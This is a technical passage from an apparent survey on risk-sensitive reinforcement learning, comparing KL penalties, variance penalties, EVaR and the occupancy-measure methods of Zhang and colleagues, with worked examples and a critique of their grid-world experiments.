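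Robust control can also limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The agent then considers every model within a fixed KL divergence of its estimate and plans for the worst one. In the safe-or-risky example, lowering the success probability from 0.7 to 0.5 takes a divergence of 0.087 nats, so an agent with a per-step limit above that always plays safe. If the true probability is 0.4, a limit of 0.192 nats is enough to include it, and the value the agent calculates is then a guaranteed minimum.

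Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft version of this problem, in which the designer fixes the penalty weight in advance instead of deriving it from a limit on the KL divergence. A limit is easier to interpret when the designer knows how wrong the model might be, and the corresponding weight depends on the rewards.

Because the two motives lead to the same equation, an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it is guarding against unlucky outcomes or an incorrect model. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) separates the two motives by letting the adversary change only the agent's beliefs about which model is true. Within each model, the agent still takes an ordinary average over random outcomes.

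In the earlier case, the gamble's success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. With the KL penalty weighted at 1 per step, the adversary raises the probability of the bad model from 50% to 60%, and the value of always-risky falls from 7 to 6.8. If the agent knew that the success probability was 0.7, this adversary could not lower the value, even though each gamble would be as uncertain as before.

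Grau-Moya and colleagues combine this with a separate KL penalty on the agent's policy, which they interpret as the effort of deliberating. They prove that a generalised form of value iteration converges to the unique solution of their recursion. The planner is pessimistic when the weight on beliefs is negative and optimistic when it is positive. Optimism can help during learning because it encourages the agent to explore.

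### Why charging for whole runs can make an agent optimistic

A KL penalty on the distribution over whole runs can combine the penalties on actions and transitions. This is harmless if the transitions are fixed, because the penalty then reduces to the sum of the penalties on actions. If the optimization can also change the transitions, the agent plans as if it could make favorable outcomes more likely.

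The problem arises in "control as inference", which treats planning as inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. Each step has a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies the prior probability of each run by exp(return/λ), as in the Gibbs formula. A run can have a high return because the agent acted well or because it was lucky, so this conditioning makes both good actions and good luck more likely.

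The losing version of the gamble succeeds with probability 0.4. When the prior gambles on half its steps and λ = 0.2, an agent with an ordinary KL penalty gambles on 38% of steps, while an agent that conditions on success gambles on 83%. The second agent gambles more because it evaluates the gamble as if it succeeded about 99% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that such an agent may take extremely dangerous actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. Both propose holding the transitions at their true probabilities and optimising only over the actions. This restores the ordinary KL penalty, which is neutral towards risk from random transitions.

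When transitions are deterministic, any change to them has infinite KL divergence, so neither an optimistic agent nor an adversary can alter them. Bhole and colleagues show that the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive problems then coincide, with or without a KL penalty on the policy. This applies to the token-by-token language models described earlier, if the reward for a finished text is fixed.

### Separate weights for actions and transitions

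Bhole and colleagues put these cases into one problem, with one KL penalty on the policy and another on the transitions. They state it as a minimisation problem, but the results carry over to maximising reward. The weight on the policy penalty is always positive. The weight on the transition penalty can have either sign, which determines whether the imagined transitions help or hurt the agent. If the transitions are fixed and only the policy is penalised, the problem reduces to the ordinary KL penalty. Letting the transitions vary and dropping the policy penalty gives exponential utility, which is risk-averse or risk-seeking depending on the sign of the transition weight.

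If both weights are equal and positive, the result is the optimistic agent that conditions on success. This case is unusually easy to compute because an exponential change of variables makes the Bellman equation linear, so one can estimate the value of a state by running the prior many times and averaging exp(return/λ). Solutions to simple tasks also combine into solutions to harder ones. The pessimistic case lacks these properties, so the easier method produces a risk-seeking agent, which is unsuitable for anyone who wants reliable returns.

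The direction of the KL divergence also matters when we fit a policy's runs, under the true transitions, to the success-conditioned distribution over runs. Minimising the divergence of the policy's runs from this target gives the ordinary, risk-neutral solution, while minimising it in the other direction gives the optimistic one.

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) reach a similar classification in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, using two parameters in one Bellman equation. The first controls how the agent averages over the prior's actions, and the second controls how it averages over next states. With an ordinary KL penalty, the second parameter is zero, so the average over next states is a plain expectation.

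Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, replace the KL divergence between the policy's runs and the target with the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a special case. If the order of the divergence is 1 + η, minimising it is equivalent to minimising an exponential criterion whose expansion is

mean cost + (η/2) × variance of the cost.

The cost includes the log probability of each action taken, which acts as the KL penalty. The agent is risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when η is negative. As η approaches −1, the policy approaches the one obtained by conditioning on success. KL divergence corresponds to η = 0, where the variance term disappears.

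A further result from Bhole and colleagues shows that the KL penalty in itself has little to do with caution. If each solution becomes the prior for the next round, expected reward never falls and the penalty gradually stops mattering. In the safe-or-risky example, with c = 10 and a first prior that gambles on 10% of steps, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by exp(0.2). After 34 rounds, the agent gambles on 99% of its steps.

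### The coherence axioms

Financial mathematics has a stricter test of what counts as a good risk measure. Ni and Lai, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, list the four axioms of a coherent measure, which assigns a number to a random cost:

- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
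- Monotonicity: a cost that is never higher than another has no higher risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a cost doubles its risk.

Variance fails all four conditions. As earlier examples showed, it doesn't change when a constant is added to a cost, and it quadruples when the cost doubles. Two identical costs together therefore have twice the variance that subadditivity allows. Variance also fails monotonicity, because a fixed high cost has less variance than an uncertain low one. Exponential utility, restated for costs, satisfies translation invariance and monotonicity but fails the other two, since doubling a gamble more than doubles its risk.

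A KL budget repairs this. Every coherent measure is the worst expected cost over some set of distributions, and if that set contains everything within a fixed KL divergence of the true distribution, the result is the entropic value at risk (EVaR). For returns, with a tail share α such as 5%, it is

EVaR = max over c > 0 of [−c log E[exp(−G/c)] − c log(1/α)].

The first term is the exponential utility with parameter c, and the corresponding KL budget is log(1/α), or about 3 nats at α = 5%. Su notes that EVaR therefore keeps most of the computational advantages of exponential utility. One solves the problem for a range of values of c and takes the best result.

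EVaR is at least as pessimistic as conditional value at risk (CVaR) with the same α. Conditioning on the worst 5% of runs gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is log 20. This equals the adversary's budget, so the adversary can choose that distribution and may find a worse one. For always-risky, the worst 5% of runs average about 4.7, while EVaR is about 4.3.

### The case for calling closeness to a prior a risk measure

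EVaR uses KL divergence to limit the adversary. KL divergence from a prior policy is a different quantity, and it isn't a function of the return. Suppose two actions give the same reward and the prior takes the first 90% of the time. Always taking the second gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, without changing the distribution of the return. Conversely, adding a catastrophic loss to an action leaves the divergence unchanged if the policy stays the same.

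One could instead test the agent's best penalised score, which does depend on the options' values. This score satisfies translation invariance and monotonicity but fails subadditivity, because the agent values spread. For example, one set of options may be worth +1 or −1 with equal prior probability, while a second set always has the opposite values. Each set alone scores above zero because the agent can shift towards the better option, but their sum scores exactly zero. A risk-averse agent would welcome the second set as a perfect hedge for the first, but adding it lowers this agent's score.

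The best argument for the other side comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They show that maximising reward minus a KL penalty on the policy is equivalent to a game against an adversary who changes the *rewards*. For a per-step weight λ, the Gibbs formula limits the adversary to subtracting amounts Δ(a) that satisfy

Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

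The agent's expected return under any such change is at least its original penalised score. The worst change reduces the reward most for the actions that the agent chooses more often than the prior does, and leaves the agent indifferent between its actions.

In the safe-or-risky example with a prior of 10% and c = 1, so that λ = 0.1, the agent gambles on 45% of steps. The adversary lowers the gamble's average reward from 0.7 to 0.549 and raises the safe reward from 0.5 to 0.549. Either action then earns 5.49 in total, equal to the agent's penalised score.

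This guarantee supports using a KL penalty when the designer doubts the reward function. Brekelmans and colleagues mention rewards learned from human preferences as a case where it is relevant. But under the limit, the adversary can lower one action's reward only if it raises another's, which is an odd description of how rewards go wrong. The changes also apply to average rewards, so the guarantee is the same whether the gamble always gives a reward of 0.7 or gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7.

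Zhang and colleagues avoid the question by defining "caution" to cover any function of the occupancy measure. That is a reasonable name for a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour, but such a penalty does not measure the spread of returns. A designer who wants both kinds of protection can combine two KL penalties, one that keeps the policy near a trusted prior and another that limits a pessimistic adversary's control of the transitions. The two weights need to be set separately, because raising the first holds the agent closer to the prior, while raising the second makes it less averse to randomness in the transitions.

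## Both penalties tested on a grid world by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues treated variance and KL divergence as two settings of a single problem, and tried each on a small grid. They start from the linear programme whose variables are the occupancy measure. Write λ for the unnormalised occupancy, d/(1 − γ), and ρ(λ) for the risk measure, which they call the caution. The agent then solves

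maximise Σₛ,ₐ λ(s,a) r(s,a) − cρ(λ)

over all non-negative λ that satisfy the flow constraints. The sum is J, and dividing λ(s,a) by the total for its state gives the policy, as before. (They call this the dual programme. Every linear programme has a partner, and without the caution the partner of this one has the values of the states as its variables.)

Besides variance and KL divergence, the 2020 version lists "peak risk", which is the largest share of time spent in any one of several danger areas, or the worst result among several tasks. It also lists a "barrier", which subtracts log(Jᵢ − bᵢ) for each task i whose expected return Jᵢ must exceed bᵢ. Any positive c is enough for the agent to meet all the requirements, because the barrier goes to infinity as Jᵢ falls to bᵢ, though Zhang and colleagues claim this only for a large enough c. A larger c keeps the agent further from the limit.

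Zhang and colleagues present caution as a way around time inconsistency. It removes the computational difficulty, since the programme chooses the whole occupancy measure at once and doesn't need Bellman's recursion. But an agent that recalculates later may still change its plan. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in a state that never gives any reward or in one where it can take either 0.5 or 1 at every step. Taking 1 gives J = 5 and a per-step variance of 0.25, while taking 0.5 gives J = 2.5 and a variance of 0.0625. At c = 20, taking 1 scores 0 and taking 0.5 scores 1.25, so the best plan is to take 0.5. If the agent starts in the better state and recalculates from there, it switches to taking 1, because it can now get that reward at every step with no variance.

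### The primal-dual algorithm

The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action. They then attach a price v(s) to each state's constraint, which gives

L(v,λ) = Σₛ μ(s)v(s) + Σₛ,ₐ λ(s,a)[r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − v(s)] − cρ(λ).

The algorithm looks for the λ that maximises the minimum of L over v. If λ violates the constraint in some state, changing v for that state can lower L without limit, so the best λ satisfies every constraint. Without the caution penalty, the best v gives the optimal value of each state, and the term in square brackets compares an action with the value of its state.

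The algorithm starts with λ spread evenly over all state-action pairs and with arbitrary prices. Each round then uses one simulated step:

1. Mix the current occupancy with a small uniform share, and draw a pair (s,a) from the mixture. Call its probability ζ. Also draw a start state s̄ from μ.
2. Run the simulator on (s,a) to get a reward R and a next state s′.
3. Set w = λ(s,a)/ζ. Lower v(s̄) by α, raise v(s) by αw and lower v(s′) by αγw, where α is a step size. Clip the prices to a fixed range.
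4. Compute a score Δ for every pair. It is minus c times the slope of the caution at that pair, and the sampled pair also gets (R + γv(s′) − v(s))/ζ.
5. Multiply each λ(s,a) by exp(βΔ), where β is another step size, and rescale λ so that its total is again 1/(1 − γ).

The algorithm returns the average of λ over all rounds. The uniform share in the first step keeps ζ away from zero, so no single sample has an enormous weight. The full algorithm also subtracts two constants in the fourth step. They cancel on average and keep every Δ at or below zero, which the convergence proof requires.

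The last step updates λ by maximising the estimated gain minus a KL divergence from the previous λ, so the algorithm uses KL divergence even when the caution is the variance. As in TRVO, this KL term only limits the size of each update and does not involve a prior.

### How many samples it needs

For a convex caution, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for an expected error of ε is of the order

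N log N × (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where N is the number of state-action pairs and σ is the steepest slope of the caution. They stress that the growth with N matches the best possible rate for a risk-neutral agent, up to logarithmic factors. The growth with the discount factor is much steeper. If σ stays the same, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by 10,000. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has N = 400, so at γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a very small c the formula gives about 2.4 billion, before an unknown constant factor.

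The λ that the algorithm returns satisfies the flow constraints only approximately, so it may not be the occupancy of any policy. Its total violation is at most (1 − γ)ε/(1 + cσ) on average. The true occupancy of the recovered policy then differs from λ by at most ε/(1 + cσ), which changes the penalised score by at most ε. Since λ scores within ε of the optimum, the recovered policy scores within 2ε of it on average.

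For a KL caution, the slope at a pair is (1 − γ)(1 + log(d/d₀)), which grows without bound in magnitude as d or d₀ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping every entry of both above a floor such as 10⁻¹⁵, and describe the resulting σ as a constant. This constant is not small, since at γ = 0.9 it can reach about 3.6, which makes the factor (1 + 2cσ)² about 66 at c = 1 and about 5,200 at c = 10.

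The KL penalty has the compensating advantage that, with the same number of samples, the expected KL divergence of the returned occupancy from the optimal one is at most ε/c (their Corollary 5.5). Because of the penalty's curvature, moving away from the optimum lowers the penalised score by at least c times the KL divergence from it, so a solution with nearly the best score must also be close to the best solution. A risk-neutral agent has no such guarantee, because two very different policies can have almost the same J.

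With ε = 0.1 and c = 10, the corollary limits the KL divergence to 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of time in any set of states is then within about 7 percentage points of its optimal value. A heavier penalty reduces the number of samples needed to reach a fixed divergence k. Setting ε = ck gives this divergence, and the number of samples is then proportional to (1/c + 2σ)²/k², which falls as c rises. However, the corollary measures distance from the penalised optimum, which can be a poor policy if the prior is poor.

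### A surrogate for the variance

Variance is outside the theorem because it is concave in the occupancy measure, so the penalised objective can have several local peaks. The 2020 version therefore introduces a second distribution d′ over state-action pairs and replaces the variance with

ρ(d,d′) = m² − 2m′m + E′[R²],

where m is the mean reward under d, and m′ and E′[R²] are the mean reward and mean squared reward under d′. If d′ = d, this is the per-step variance. To keep the two distributions close, the objective also subtracts M/2 times the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

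Completing the square gives

ρ(d,d′) = (m − m′)² + (E′[R²] − m′²).

The second bracket is the variance of the reward under d′, which doesn't depend on d. If the designer fixes d′, the penalty therefore depends only on how far the agent's mean reward is from m′, not on the spread of its rewards.

The 2021 conference version fixes d′ in just this way. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, in *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures*, take d′ to be "some predetermined distribution", leave out the M term, and note that the penalty is now convex. That brings it under the theorem, but it no longer penalises variance. Apart from a constant, the objective is

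m/(1 − γ) − c(m − m′)²,

which rises with m until m = m′ + 1/(2c(1 − γ)) and falls after that. All policies with the same mean reward tie. If no policy can reach the turning point, the agent picks the risk-neutral policy.

In the safe-or-risky example, if d′ is the occupancy of the always-safe policy, then m′ = 0.5 and the turning point is 0.5 + 5/c. The agent gambles on every step for any c up to 25, whereas a penalty on the true per-step variance stops this at about c = 9.5. At c = 50 the agent gambles on half its steps, and it would do the same if the risky action always paid 0.7. Replacing the safe action's 0.5 with a coin toss between 0 and 1 wouldn't change any score, because the mean is still 0.5. If d′ is instead the occupancy of the always-risky policy, the agent gambles on every step however large c is.

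The 2020 version avoids this by letting d′ move. Its scheme, called block-coordinate ascent, alternates between two steps:

1. Hold d fixed and find the best d′, which has an exact formula. This shifts weight away from pairs whose rewards tend to be far from m.
2. Hold d′ fixed and find the best d with the primal-dual algorithm.

Aversion to spread comes from the choice of d′, which favours steady rewards, and the M term then pulls d towards d′. The result depends heavily on M. In the safe-or-risky example with c = 9.5, M = 1 is too loose, and the scheme settles on gambling on 72% of steps while d′ never gambles. Gambling on 72% of steps scores 4.93 on the true objective, less than either always-safe or always-risky. With M = 100, the scheme ends up gambling on about 1% or 100% of steps, depending on whether it starts below or above about 50%. It is also very slow, since a round that starts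 from 60% raises the share by only about 0.04 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the scheme reaches an approximate stationary point of the surrogate, where small changes to d or d′ bring almost no improvement. This point may not be the best one, even for the surrogate. Their bound on the remaining slope is proportional to (c²N²/M + M)ε, so a very large M makes the surrogate accurate but weakens the guarantee. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε and the samples per round as 1/ε², so the total number of samples grows as 1/ε³.

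The abstract of the 2021 journal version by Zhang and colleagues reports convergence to Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points for non-convex risks. These points satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but they too may be only locally optimal. In a small known model, the grid of guesses described earlier avoids this problem.

### The variance test

Both experiments use a 10-by-10 grid on which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side.

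In the variance test, two routes lead from the start to the goal, and some squares have negative rewards. The variance-penalised agent took the route that avoids the more negative squares, and the risk-neutral agent didn't. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimated the mean and variance of the discounted return from 100 simulated trajectories. The two agents had comparable means, but the penalised agent had lower variance.

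Zhang and colleagues show these results only as curves and do not state final values. Judging by the axes in the conference version, the mean returns lie roughly between 1 and 3 and the variances roughly between 1 and 3.5 over 50 million iterations. The variance could therefore have fallen by a factor of at most about 3.5, and the standard deviation by a factor of less than 2. If both agents had a mean return of 2, Cantelli's inequality would limit the probability of a return of 0 or less to 47% at a variance of 3.5 and to 20% at a variance of 1.

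The agent was penalised for the variance of single rewards, while the plot shows the variance of the return, which can behave quite differently. The return variance fell without being penalised directly, which makes the result more interesting. But the maze is a favourable case, because random slips into very negative squares increase both variances, so avoiding those squares reduces both. The test provides little evidence about processes in which good and bad rewards come in long streaks, where the per-step variance leaves out most of the risk.

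The test also does not show how much average reward the agent would give up for lower variance. When two routes have almost the same mean, even a small penalty makes the agent choose the steadier one, and it loses almost no average reward by doing so. A harder test would make the steady route clearly worse on average and vary c to measure the trade-off. Neither the 2020 version nor the conference version gives the value of c used here.

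The conference version also doesn't specify which variance penalty the experiment used, and it defines both the true per-step variance and the surrogate with a fixed d′ under the heading of variance risk. It reports the same experiment as the 2020 version, so the alternating scheme may well have produced the curves. If the experiment used a fixed d′ instead, any fall in variance would have been a side effect of limiting the mean reward.

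### The KL test

For the KL test, Zhang and colleagues first trained a risk-neutral policy on a grid with a reward of −5 in a dark region, 0.3 in a light region and 1 at the goal. The probability p of moving in the chosen direction was 0.4, so most moves slipped sideways. They used this policy's occupancy measure as the prior. They then changed the reward in the dark region to 0, raised p to 0.6, and trained one agent with a KL penalty and another without.

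The penalised agent learned faster and spent less time in the dark region. The plots cover 100,000 iterations, with mean reward on an axis from about 0.5 to 2.5 and time in unrewarding states on an axis from 0 to 6%. The penalty therefore reduced time in those states by at most about 6 percentage points.

A risk-neutral agent that has finished learning has the highest possible J, so the penalised agent could earn more only by learning faster. It had a head start, because its prior already contained the layout of the grid and the location of the goal. A fairer comparison would start the risk-neutral agent's training from the same prior policy and show how much an agent earns on the new grid by just copying the prior.

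The prior policy came from an environment with different dynamics, so the baseline guarantee may not apply, but this did no visible harm here. The dark region was still a poor place to be, since its reward was 0 and the light region's was 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to fear conditioning, in which a mouse that has received electric shocks from its food supply refuses to eat even after the current is off. They use this to illustrate how past experience shapes later behaviour, but it also shows a drawback of the penalty. The mouse goes hungry because it can't tell that the danger has passed. Similarly, the penalty would have discouraged the agent from entering the dark region even if that region had become the most rewarding part of the grid.

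The plots show only mean reward and time in unrewarding states, so this test provides no evidence about the spread of returns. Of the four meanings of reliability in the first section, the variance test measures consistency across runs, and the KL test measures time in bad states.

### Comparisons the tests leave out

Neither test compares the two penalties on the same task, and each uses only a risk-neutral agent as a baseline. Neither includes a method that penalises the return variance directly, such as the one by Tamar and colleagues, or an agent with an action-level KL penalty. The 2020 and conference versions give no error bars and don't state how many times each agent was trained.

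The missing error bars matter most for the variance. With 100 normally distributed returns, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 14% of its value, so two estimates have to differ by about 40% to be clearly distinct. The estimates are even less precise if the returns are skewed, which is likely in a maze with a few very bad squares. The comparison would also need repeated training runs, because a single run could favour either agent by luck.

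According to the journal abstract, the approach improves the reliability of reward accumulation without extra computation compared with risk-neutral solvers. For a KL penalty, this is a fair description of the computation per update, but the theorem requires more updates as c grows. The variance scheme adds an outer loop that solves a whole problem in every round. In their conference slides, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2021) more accurately call both tests "Proof of Concept Experiments".

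### Later work on occupancy objectives

In *CAT*, El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) later extended the framework to agents that transfer knowledge from earlier tasks to a new one. They weigh return against caution because existing transfer methods often fail to keep the agent safe when unforeseen risks appear. This setting is similar to the KL test, where the environment changed after the agent had learned.

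A table with one entry per state-action pair is manageable for 400 pairs but not for a robot or a game. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* that earlier unified methods for such objectives were limited to tables. Larger problems are difficult because the learner has to estimate the occupancy measure while it improves the policy.

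Another approach is to adjust the policy directly instead of the occupancy measure. Ying, in *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, proves that this can reach the global optimum if the objective is concave in the occupancy measure, even though it isn't concave in the policy. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for the tabular algorithm with a simulator. A KL penalty gives a concave objective of this kind, but a penalty on the per-step variance doesn't. (The "variance reduction" in the title refers to the noise in the gradient estimates.)

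### One run or the average of many

A more basic objection applies to every curved penalty on the occupancy measure d. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that d is an average over infinitely many runs, while a trading strategy or a robot may run only once. This doesn't affect expected reward, which is linear in d. But for a convex penalty, by Jensen's inequality, the average penalty over single runs is at least as large as the penalty on the averaged occupancy, and the two can favour different policies.

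In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent has 12 steps per run to imitate an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. A policy that takes past states into account can match these proportions exactly in every run. The best policy for the averaged objective chooses at random and misses them in some runs. If an agent could pick either state freely and chose the first with probability 1/3 at each step, it would make exactly four visits to that state, as needed to match the expert, in only 24% of runs.

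Mutti and colleagues also tested an objective based on CVaR, in which the agent chooses between safe and risky investments over five steps. The best policy for a single run adapted to how the run had gone so far and did significantly better than the best policy for the averaged objective. They prove that the loss from optimising the wrong objective shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs, so it matters most when there is only one run.

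They suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues showed that it remains with discounting, which the framework of Zhang and colleagues uses. In their three-state process from the first section, the agent moves at random to one of two final states and stays there. If the prior does the same, the averaged occupancy KL is zero, but each single run has a KL divergence of 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62, from the prior's average. An agent that copied the prior exactly would therefore still incur a single-run KL penalty.

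For strongly convex penalties, they prove that the gap is at least a constant times the variance of the single-run occupancies, divided by the number of runs. For KL divergence in this example, this lower bound is 0.20 for one run, and the actual gap is 0.62.

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) give a method for the single-run problem. They add the occupancy accumulated so far to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary decision process, and choose each action by simulating a tree of possible futures. They stop each run after H steps, which worsens the objective by at most 8Lγᴴ, where L bounds how fast the objective can change. At γ = 0.9 and L = 1, 64 steps keep this error below 0.01. The method did better than the baselines in experiments on exploration, imitation and worst-case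 losses.

Computing the per-step variance within each run and then averaging over runs would be worse for reliability than using the original per-step variance, because it leaves out (1 − γ)²Var(G), the part due to differences between runs. In the earlier process with a good state and a bad state, always staying would then incur no penalty, although its return variance is 25.
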